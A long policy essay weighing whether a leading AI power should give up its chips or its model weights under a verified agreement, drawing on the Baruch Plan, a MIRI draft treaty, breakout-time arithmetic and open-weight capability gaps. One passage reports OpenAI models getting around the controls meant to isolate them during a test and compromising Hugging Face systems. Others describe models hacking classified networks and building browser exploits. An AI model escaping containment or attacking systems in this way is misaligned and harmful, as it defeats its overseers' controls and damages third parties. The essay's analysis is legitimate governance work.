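# Compute or model weights: what a leading AI power should give up in a verified agreement

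## The two assets and what a leader would have to prove

Using an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model requires compute and model weights. Compute means the chips that train and run AI models, along with the data centres that house them. Model weights are the numbers, up to trillions of them, that training produces and that make up the trained model. They are stored in an ordinary file. A state or company that leads in AI has more chips than its rivals or better weights, and often both.

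A leading AI power might one day offer to give up its lead if rivals also give something up or agree not to overtake it. Relinquishment means giving up a capability one already holds, in a way that lets rivals check that it is gone. It differs from a promise not to build something, such as a cap on the size of future training runs. It is still unclear whether the leader should give up its chips or its model weights.

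Rivals would have good reason for doubt. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the assurance dilemma, in which two adversaries may both gain from a deal and still refuse it because neither knows that the other will keep its word. The paper cites an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable. He replied that he did not know, partly because China might carry on.

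The United States met the same difficulty in 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control every dangerous atomic activity, from raw uranium onwards. Under the terms of his speech, published by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after controls and penalties were in place and working. A country giving up such weapons, Baruch said, needs "more than words to reassure it". The American cuts would have come in stages, each depending on a stage of international control, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were set up. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from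 Los Alamos National Laboratory, neither side moved because the Americans feared that without inspection the Soviets would build bombs in secret (they were already trying to), while the Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Baruch also wanted to remove the great powers' veto over punishments, and Moscow might have refused any version of the plan. But an AI leader would face the same deadlock over timing. If it gives up its asset before inspection works, it gets nothing certain in return, and if inspection comes first, its rivals must accept inspection while the leader keeps its advantage.

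### How a model comes into being

Training is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights. It starts with a network whose weights are more or less random and a very large body of data, mostly text and code for a language model. The chips run a batch of data through the network, measure how far its predictions are from the right answers, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this with new batches for weeks or months. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

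Developers give the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, which measure AI hardware against the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. An H100 does about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second at the precision common in training. A chip-year is the computation one H100-equivalent does in a year, or about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP if the chip never idles. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 3,200 chip-years, or roughly 13,000 chips for three months. Real runs need more because chips are idle some of the time.

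Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference, and it also takes chips. The operator loads the weights into the chips' memory, and the chips compute each answer piece by piece. A single request takes little computing, but serving millions of users or running a hundred thousand copies of a model at once takes data centres full of chips.

Weights are therefore useless to someone with no chips. Someone with chips but no weights is better placed, because they can train new weights if they have data and know-how. Know-how matters a great deal, but no inspector can remove it from people's heads. The American committee whose report Baruch adapted reasoned similarly about the bomb and aimed its controls at uranium. Summerscales quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein as saying that no amount of knowledge makes an atomic bomb without raw uranium.

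### Chips and files compared

Compute is the closest thing in AI to uranium. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse report that many experts consider it the most governable part of the field because it is traceable, quantifiable and produced by a highly concentrated supply chain. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but it is hard to estimate how many a leader could keep elsewhere.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse concede that the comparison with uranium has limits. Inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, and a weapon needs much higher enrichment than a power station, but computations leave no physical traces. A rival that counts chips can therefore learn what their owner could do, but very little about what the owner has done with them. Assumptions about scarcity can also turn out to be wrong. The planners of 1946 thought uranium ore was rare, but Summerscales writes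 that by the 1950s it had proved more abundant and controlling the mines was no longer workable.

Nobody can count copies of a model's weights the way they can count chips, because a new chip has to come out of a factory, while anyone with access to the weights can copy the file. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A copy works exactly as well as the original and leaves the original untouched. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, its developer has no way to take it back.

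The two assets also differ in cost. An owner of compute pays for every chip, and then for the power and the building. With weights, nearly all the money goes into the research and training run that produce the first copy, and each further copy takes only a little disk space. A leader that scraps half its chips would have to buy replacements, but one that deletes ninety-nine of a hundred copies of a model can restore them from the remaining copy for almost nothing.

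Both assets lose value with time. Chips wear out, and newer ones do more work for the same electricity. Weights do not wear out, but a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at a given time, loses that status when enough better models appear. Rivals who make concessions in exchange for the surrender of a particular model may soon find that it is obsolete.

The AI chips that train a frontier model can also serve ordinary customers or run scientific work, so a leader who gives them up loses those uses too. Inference-only chips, designed to run existing models but to be impractical for training new ones, could reduce that loss. Weights also have many uses. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) lists military uses of AI from intelligence analysis and targeting to routine back-office work, and one general model may serve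 several of them. But a leader can delete its newest model and keep serving customers with an older one. Giving up weights would therefore probably harm the civilian economy less than giving up chips, which may also make it a less convincing concession.

### What a rival may fear

A rival that receives such an offer might worry about any of three dangers, and proof that resolves one worry may not resolve another.

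*Large-scale use of existing models.* The leader might keep running many copies of its models to write software, sift intelligence, probe networks or do research. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, says China's armed forces have sought to use AI to speed up their decisions and so act before an adversary can. This kind of advantage depends on how many copies run and how fast, and therefore on the number of chips.

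*One damaging act with a few copies.* The rival worries about a single cyberattack, or help with a biological weapon. AI models have already broken into other people's systems. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* recounts a disclosure by the US developer OpenAI that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was a containment failure in a test, so it doesn't show how few copies a deliberate attack would need. This fear concerns both kept weights, which are copies of a model that a party still holds after it claims to have given up its capability, and residual compute, which is the chips a party still has after relinquishment, whether permitted or hidden. A small amount of each might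 be enough for one such act.

*A later return to the race.* The leader might surrender the asset honestly, wait, and start again. Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an agreement would need to reach the forbidden capability. Baruch gave an early estimate in his speech. He thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an international plant might need only 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. Nuclear inspectors still use breakout time to decide how often to visit. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse doubt that anyone can calculate it for AI with similar confidence, because new capabilities can arrive unexpectedly and the link between training compute and performance is poorly understood. A leader that had deleted its best model might also recover faster through distillation, which means training a model, often a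 smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case a rival's.

Inspection could lengthen the warning time. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware could make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for the laboratories and data centres that inspectors can enter, but much less so for undeclared sites.

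### Showing that something exists, and showing that no more exists

A leader can easily show that it has a certain chip or model by opening the data centre or letting a rival's experts question the model. To prove that it has given up its chips or weights, it must show that no more exist beyond what inspectors have seen. Watching a machine wipe a disk can prove that the copy on that disk is gone, but the central difficulty with deleted weights is whether any procedure can prove that no other copies exist.

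Nuclear inspectors have worked on a version of this problem for decades. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the method used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. A facility measures all its nuclear material and sends the agency a list of every item's type, quantity, form and location. The agency then draws up a balance. If a plant began the period with 100 kilograms, received 20 and shipped 30, it should hold 90, and if inspectors find 88, someone must explain the missing two. The agency also compares the state's declarations with its inspectors' findings and outside information such as trade data, news reports and scientific papers, because a balance of declared material cannot by itself reveal an undeclared plant.

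Krawec's AI counterpart is a hardware inventory, in which data-centre operators would confidentially report their chips, servers, memory and networking equipment to a central authority. She rates its feasibility as low for now, since no authority has the power to demand such reports. The logic of a material balance still applies to chips, because any that have been made and have not broken or gone abroad must be somewhere in the country. It does not apply to weights, because copying a file uses up nothing that an inspector could find missing.

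How completely a leader must prove it has given up an asset depends on what its rival fears. Suppose a leader with a million chips gives up 99 per cent and hides the other 10,000. It has lost nearly all its capacity for large-scale use, so a rival worried only about that could tolerate the cheating. But 10,000 chips might still be enough for one damaging act, so a rival who fears that would get little reassurance. With weights, a leader can hardly keep just a small part, because a single hidden copy is the whole model.

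### Where official talks stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have offered to give up its chips or its weights, though a private offer could easily have stayed out of the news. The United States and China have set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks noted before the November round that neither has any means of verification or enforcement. The White House accord that President Trump and six US technology companies signed in September is voluntary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that a follow-up meeting on 3 December set deadlines for an external auditor (31 December) and for minimum internal controls (31 January 2027), but produced nothing about giving up hardware or models.

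Neither government sounds close to making an offer. Trump and China's President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that American laboratories need to keep their lead. In the week of the summit, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres overseas. The Global Times commentary, an opinion piece in Chinese state media, insists that China will not give up its right to develop advanced technologies, but says that the Cold War principle of reciprocal constraints still applies. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs,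 2026) reports that the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal warned in November that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The journal did not call for slowing down. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

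## The case for giving up compute

Weights are useless without chips. Supporters of an agreement centred on compute therefore argue that if a leading power gave up its chips and rivals could verify this, the rivals would have much less reason to care how many copies of its models remained. The argument holds only if outsiders can keep track of chips and a model is fairly harmless on the few chips they miss.

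### Why chips are easier to control

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues explained in detail why outsiders might keep track of chips, though they wrote mainly about how governments could regulate AI. The nineteen authors came from OpenAI, universities and think tanks. They claimed that four properties together set compute apart from data, algorithms and trained models: outsiders can detect it, owners can exclude others from it, anyone can measure it, and very few companies can make it.

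Large clusters are easy to notice. Sastry and colleagues calculated that 20,000 H100s, the size of a supercomputer Amazon's cloud business had recently announced, would draw more than 25 megawatts even without networking and cooling. The building around such a cluster can cover several football fields, and its owner needs permits and a big grid connection. They acknowledge that someone could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though nobody had yet shown this working for an AI supercomputer. Most large data centres also hold ordinary computers rather than AI chips, so a satellite photograph of a building is not enough to tell which kind it contains.

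Economists call a good excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and a chip busy with one person's work cannot do another's at the same time. But once someone publishes an algorithm, everyone can use it at once. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Chips are also easy to measure. Each type has a known speed, memory and bandwidth, so two governments could agree on how much computing power a given stock provides. They could do this without affecting most of the computer industry, since data-centre AI chips made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, by one estimate.

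Sastry and colleagues scored compute high on detectability, measurability, excludability and concentration of supply. They scored a trained model low on the first two, medium on excludability and high on concentration of supply. These scores are judgements, and the last one is a little too high, because only the first copy of a frontier model is hard to make.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

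Making an AI chip takes several companies, and some of them have few or no alternatives. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use short-wavelength light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses them to make processors that its customers design. Its main customer for AI chips is Nvidia, which had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the usual kind of AI chip, according to figures up to 2023 cited by Sastry and colleagues.

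A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Two or three companies dominate the market for this memory. Other plants then combine the processor and memory in one package, test it and build it into servers. Cloud companies and AI developers install the servers in data centres.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give more recent figures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that campaigns against building AI much smarter than people. They estimate that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and think only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Inspectors at those plants and at the memory factories could record nearly every new AI chip, then check that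 each one turned up in a declared data centre.

The chip supply chain is harder to use for verification when the country under inspection is the United States. Chinese inspectors would need sales records from Nvidia and TSMC to count the chips American companies had bought, and they would have to trust those records. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. China has a growing chip industry, which would be harder for American inspectors to monitor. Sastry and colleagues warn that export controls give China a reason to build a supply chain with no US involvement. If that happened, each side would depend on records from an industry that the other controlled.

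### Why hidden copies might not matter

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a version of the central argument. Governments can be confident that nobody is secretly developing dangerous AI if they have accounted for nearly all AI chips and verified that those chips are doing something else. They can reach this conclusion without searching anyone's files.

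Giving up chips also limits the use of models that already exist. Suppose a leader claims to have deleted its best model and a rival suspects that a copy survives. Inspectors would have to search everywhere the copy could be stored to settle the matter. If the leader gives up its chips instead, the rival does not need to find the copy, because the copy needs chips to run. The same is true of copies that a departing employee took home, and of a model that the leader trained in secret, which an agreement to delete named models would not cover.

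If the leader gives up compute, its rival gets an upper limit on how much AI the leader can run, whatever weights it has kept. Sastry and colleagues guessed that running one copy of a large model might take only a few dozen chips. If the figure is 50, a leader with a million chips can run 20,000 copies at once. After giving up 99 per cent of its chips, it can run 200. That would reassure a rival that feared large numbers of AI programmers or analysts, though 200 copies might be enough for one cyberattack.

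Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on compute do little about small deployments, especially when the weights are easy to get. Some specialised models also take little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took under 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. The value of giving up compute therefore depends heavily on how many chips could stay undeclared and on what a strong model can do with as few as 16 of them.

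### The agreement that MIRI drafted

Scher and colleagues have drafted treaty language for how governments could keep track of chips. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think it could cause human extinction. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards it, perhaps for decades. They did not design the agreement for a leader that wants to prove it has stepped back, but such a leader would need most of the same mechanisms.

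*Limits on training.* Members would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Some models that were already public in 2025 had used more than that, including China's DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. Smaller runs would need no permission. The authors count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the upper limit by mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people using the ones with open weights, so for existing models they would ban only further training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

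Each member would have 120 days to locate every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared, monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Members would submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. They would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Governments would look for unregistered chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and spies. A broken chip would count as a working one until the coalition had certified its destruction.

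Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. The number also fits the training limits. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A thousand hidden chips running at the same speed would reach 10<sup>24</sup> in 12 days. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones. In their view, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the world's stock.

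Inspectors would track new chips from the factories that make the processors and memory to the sites that install them. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition's executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, could also cap yearly output to keep members from stockpiling chips and then leaving.

At declared sites, inspectors could check what the chips were doing by using cameras and measuring power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check the declarations. Another option is to slow the connections between chips. Training needs much faster connections than inference, so chips with slow connections can run a model but can hardly train one. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

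Scher and colleagues admit that it is far easier to check that chips are not training a new model than to check that an existing model is not doing dangerous work. They thought this tolerable because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, but they expected the problem to grow if models improved before an agreement came into force. Their draft also restricts research, since an agreement that counted only chips would weaken every year as algorithms improved. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do work that takes 432 today.

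### Why the draft keeps the chips

The draft does not require members to destroy their chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destruction would have a real advantage. A country that abandoned the agreement with its chips intact might get far before others could stop it, but it might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world had scrapped its AI chips and closed the factories. They still prefer monitoring because people could keep using existing AI services and states would have a reason to join if they could own chips under supervision. They also believe that inspectors could track chips and verify their use well enough. They concede that they may have struck the wrong balance.

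Under the draft, a leader that wants to prove it has given something up would keep its chips and models and accept rules on their use, which is closer to a promise than to relinquishment. It could expel the inspectors and start training the next day. The draft would also give only limited reassurance to a rival worried about thousands of AI analysts, because it is meant to let existing models keep running.

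If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister text that accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, does allow the treaty's council to make a state that breaks the rules give up AI hardware. That is a penalty, so a leader that volunteered to scrap its chips would be going well beyond what either text asks of a state in good standing. It could still use the procedure for certifying destroyed chips.

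Scrapping chips would also remove one of the hardest problems in verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined how states had checked three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with preparation, verifying an AI treaty need be no harder than nuclear verification has been. That preparation includes developing secure, affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing their owners' secrets. Scher and colleagues cited a 2024 estimate that good on-chip methods would take two to five years to develop, and more than a year later they knew of no significant progress. The leader would not need these methods for shredded chips, which have no workloads to check or secrets to leak, but would still need them for any chips it kept.

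### Chips as uranium, weights as bomb designs

People who favour compute controls often compare AI with nuclear weapons. They usually liken chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, and weights to the bomb's design. States have kept the number of nuclear powers small mainly by controlling the material, even though a good deal of design knowledge has leaked. By analogy, an AI agreement could tolerate leaked weights if it controlled the chips.

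The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material has some merit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that both have civilian and military uses, are expensive and come from a few producers. Chips may even be easier to control, because their production is more concentrated. Sastry and colleagues cite between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of nuclear-related equipment under international export controls, while some steps in making AI chips have only one.

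*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that had failed to satisfy an international AI agency's inspectors. This would restrain countries that do not yet have many chips. The leader would face inspections but could keep the chips it already has.

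Arms reduction treaties are a better precedent for a leader that surrenders hardware. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, listed by name. The START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. Both treaties covered objects that a rival could count, and chips are attractive for the same reason.

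The comparison with uranium fails in several places. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with radiation detectors, and inspectors cannot use methods that match radiation to a particular material. A bomb also consumes its uranium, whereas a hidden chip can keep running models for as long as it works.

Substitutes are a bigger problem, because many poor chips can do some of the work of a few good ones, whereas a state cannot make a bomb from power-station uranium, however much it collects. Sastry and colleagues think that buyers who cannot get the best chips will look for ways to use more of the lesser kind. They see no basic technical reason why someone could not train a model on many linked gaming processors, though less efficiently. An agreement that covers only the best chips leaves this route open, but extending it to every gaming computer would be intolerable.

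The comparison is weakest where it likens weights to a bomb design. Sastry and colleagues point to historical cases in which states had information about weapon design but could not build a weapon, because they still had to produce the material. Weights are the finished result of training, so someone with moderate skill who obtains them can skip the enormous computation that went into them and needs far fewer chips to run the model. Weights are therefore closer to a finished weapon than to a blueprint, and they can be copied with almost no effort.

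That does not refute the inference about idle copies, since even a finished weapon needs its launcher, but it makes the remaining chips more dangerous than the uranium analogy suggests. A state with a bomb design but too little uranium for one bomb has no weapon, while a state with frontier weights and a few dozen chips may have a working frontier model.

### What it would cost

The most obvious objection to giving up chips is the expense. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of an H100 at about $31,000, so a million would cost about $31 billion, before the buildings and power supply. The owner would also lose what the chips earn. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that inference made up 80 to 90 per cent of machine-learning work according to Nvidia, and 90 per cent according to Amazon's cloud business. Those figures predate ChatGPT, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that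 a leader that scrapped most of its chips would mainly be cutting off service to customers. MIRI acknowledges that even its milder plan would hurt industry and financial markets.

Private companies own most of these chips. Scher and colleagues note that the US government can seize property for public purposes under the Fifth Amendment, but it has to compensate the owners. Taxpayers would then pay for the surrender, and a president who proposed it would have to justify the expense.

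Supporters can reply that the size of the loss makes the offer more believable. A leader that deletes its model weights loses nothing as long as one copy survives, so an honest leader and a cheat would both be willing to do it, and a rival learns very little by watching. A leader that scraps 99 per cent of its chips loses most of its ability to run AI at scale. A cheat would be reluctant to do this because it wants to keep that ability.

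This reply is convincing up to a point. Scrapping chips reassures rivals because the leader can no longer use them, whereas burning $31 billion in cash would give rivals no reason to think it had stopped. The reassurance is much weaker if the leader can easily replace the chips or was about to discard them anyway. Scher and colleagues put the useful life of an AI chip at only a few years, so a leader could give up its oldest machines at little real loss. A careful rival would ask for cuts measured in H100-equivalents that include newer chips, and for a limit on new purchases.

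Exceptions for commercial use, such as letting the leader keep inference-only chips for its customers, would reduce its losses from giving up compute. But those chips could also run weights the leader had secretly kept, so the rival would again have to check what the chips were running.

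## The case for giving up model weights

Scrapping chips ends all the work they do, including work that no rival fears. An agreement centred on weights would be narrower. The leader would delete its most capable models but keep its data centres and go on running older models in them.

The argument for giving up weights is that a model's capabilities are in its weights. The same data centre can help a hospital read X-rays with a modest model or search foreign networks for weaknesses with a model that is good at hacking. Deleting the hacking model removes the danger without affecting the X-ray work, whereas scrapping half the chips halves the leader's capacity for both.

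Cuts in compute would also affect people who have little to do with frontier AI. According to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, frontier labs did not use most AI compute as of May 2026, though Anthropic and OpenAI might soon take a much larger share. Much of the rest serves firms and public bodies that could keep using older models.

Far fewer organisations hold frontier weights than hold compute. Millions of people use the best American models, but they send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the file. A treaty could list the models to delete on a single page, as long as it named files rather than products. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has vetted. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements, describes Mythos as the same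 underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Deleting Mythos and keeping Fable would achieve little, because whoever holds the weights can change the safeguards.

Deletion would also hold back developers who use the leader's models for distillation, which means training their own models on another model's outputs. They could no longer collect new outputs from the deleted models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of them deny it. If the belief is right, deletion would set back the leader's rival too, which might make the offer easier to defend in Washington but less welcome in Beijing.

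### Breakout time as a common measure

An essay published in September 2026, shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi, proposes comparing the two assets using the method of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. That deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Negotiators would work out how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or help people carry out biological attacks. They would then set the limits so that this would take at least two to three years.

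Under this rule, even a harmless model can be too advanced to keep. Current models already help researchers build the next ones, so the author expects going from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to dangerous AI to take less time than going from 60 to 80. A cheat who started at 80 per cent might reach dangerous AI before anyone noticed. The two to three years include a margin for error, because the author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months.

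The author believed in September that fully self-improving AI was only one or two years away at the current pace, so a freeze at the existing frontier would give too little warning. The author's "gut instinct" was to destroy the weights of at least GPT-6, which OpenAI had just released, and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, but no test or calculation supports this choice of models.

The essay also suggests that limits on models can be traded against limits on chips. A pause that allowed GPT-6 and up to N chips might have about the same breakout time as one that allowed the weaker Fable 5.0 and up to 2N chips. The figures are only an illustration, but the trade-off follows if breakout time is roughly the computation still needed divided by the chips available. Suppose a team that starts from GPT-6 needs a million chip-years to reach a dangerous model. With 500,000 chips, it would take two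 years. If a team that starts from Fable 5.0 needs two million chip-years, it would also take two years with a million chips. In practice, doubling the chips probably cuts the time by less than half, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

On this view, a leader that deleted GPT-6 could keep twice as much compute for its hospitals and companies while giving its rival the same warning time. But the rival would have to believe that the weights were gone. With the numbers above, a leader that secretly kept GPT-6 and ran it on the million chips would break out in one year instead of the two years the agreement was meant to guarantee.

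The proposal combines the deletion of weights with a cap on the chips any one party may hold, monitoring of existing chips, and a ban on research into more efficient algorithms. The limits could tighten later. If someone leaked a better training method, the supervising authority might order the destruction of another model. If someone published the weights of a powerful model, the authority would lower the cap on chips, since nobody could recall the model.

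### When limits on training are not enough

Supporters of chip controls concede part of the case for giving up weights. Scher and colleagues write that their plan works only if governments stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model. They say that once a model exists that could cause catastrophic harm through inference, governments must control inference as well as training. The same applies to a model that can do much of the work of AI development, because it could speed up the discovery of algorithms efficient enough to make up for the missing hardware. They add that inference controls would be more invasive than the controls they propose.

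Giving up model weights matters most if the agreement lets the leader keep its chips under supervision, because the leader could otherwise keep both a dangerous model and the means to run it at scale. It matters much less if the leader scraps nearly all its chips.

It is uncertain whether the models of 2026 meet either of MIRI's conditions. The evidence on cyberattacks is the most worrying. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release because it could be used to attack computer systems. In a June article for Persuasion, Andrea Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, as saying Mythos had broken into almost all of their classified systems within hours. If those systems were running normally and people were defending them, Mythos was already close to being able to cause a catastrophe. But Miotti does not say how much access the model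 had at the start or whether anyone tried to stop it. He also runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so the quotation deserves some caution.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how well AI models can hack, also saw a sharp rise in their abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) ranks the April gains by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest since AISI began testing. However, AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected target.

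A third piece of evidence comes from GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment with it. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before the updated browser reaches users, and for six releases GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks that needed one click from the victim. Ordinary criminals could afford the cost of roughly $1,000 per release, although Firefox could shorten the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it.

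None of these results shows that a model could kill large numbers of people or disable a country. As for the other condition, the essay's author thought that GPT-6 could not improve itself unaided but would greatly speed up AI research. That is the opinion of someone who wanted the model deleted. The cyber results still make it unwise to assume, as MIRI did in 2025, that existing models are safe to leave running. A negotiator worried about existing models would have to ask for controls on inference, deep cuts in chips, or deletion of the models.

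### The floor set by open-weight models

Deleting model weights can't set anyone back further than the best model the public can download. If a leading power deleted every model it had trained, its engineers could download an open-weight one the same afternoon, and so could its rival's. The value of a deletion agreement therefore depends on how far the best open-weight model is behind the frontier.

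In general ability, the best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

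Going by Epoch's scores, a leader would also have to delete many models to reach the floor. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2. Deleting GPT-5.5 alone would have made little difference, since GPT-5.4 scored 156.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6. To bring the American frontier down to the level of Kimi K2.6, four companies would have had to delete at least a dozen versions of their models. The scores are imprecise, however, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5.

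The gap is somewhat wider for hacking. AISI gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, 70 short tasks and found that it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had it attack simulated networks by itself. On one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

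CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, though significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The next contender, Kimi K3, did better in a joint British and American evaluation but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. The lag may have stopped shrinking. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the newest version, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures alone do not show a trend.

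### What a deletion buys

The most recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), dates from 3 December. It used an index of general ability to find when a closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If every developer had deleted its closed models above the floor that day, the frontier would have gone back to about where it stood at the start of September. Based on AISI's and Barry's estimates, it would have gone back four to seven months in hacking.

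That is less than the breakout essay calls for. The essay put self-improving AI 12 to 24 months away. Deleting weights down to the floor would add four to seven months, for a total of 16 to 31 months against a target of 24 to 36. Deletion alone would reach the bottom of the target only if the danger had originally been at least 17 to 20 months away. Even this sum is generous, because it assumes developers would make up the lag at their usual pace, while a leader repeating its own work already knows how to do it. The rest of the warning time would have to come from cuts in chips.

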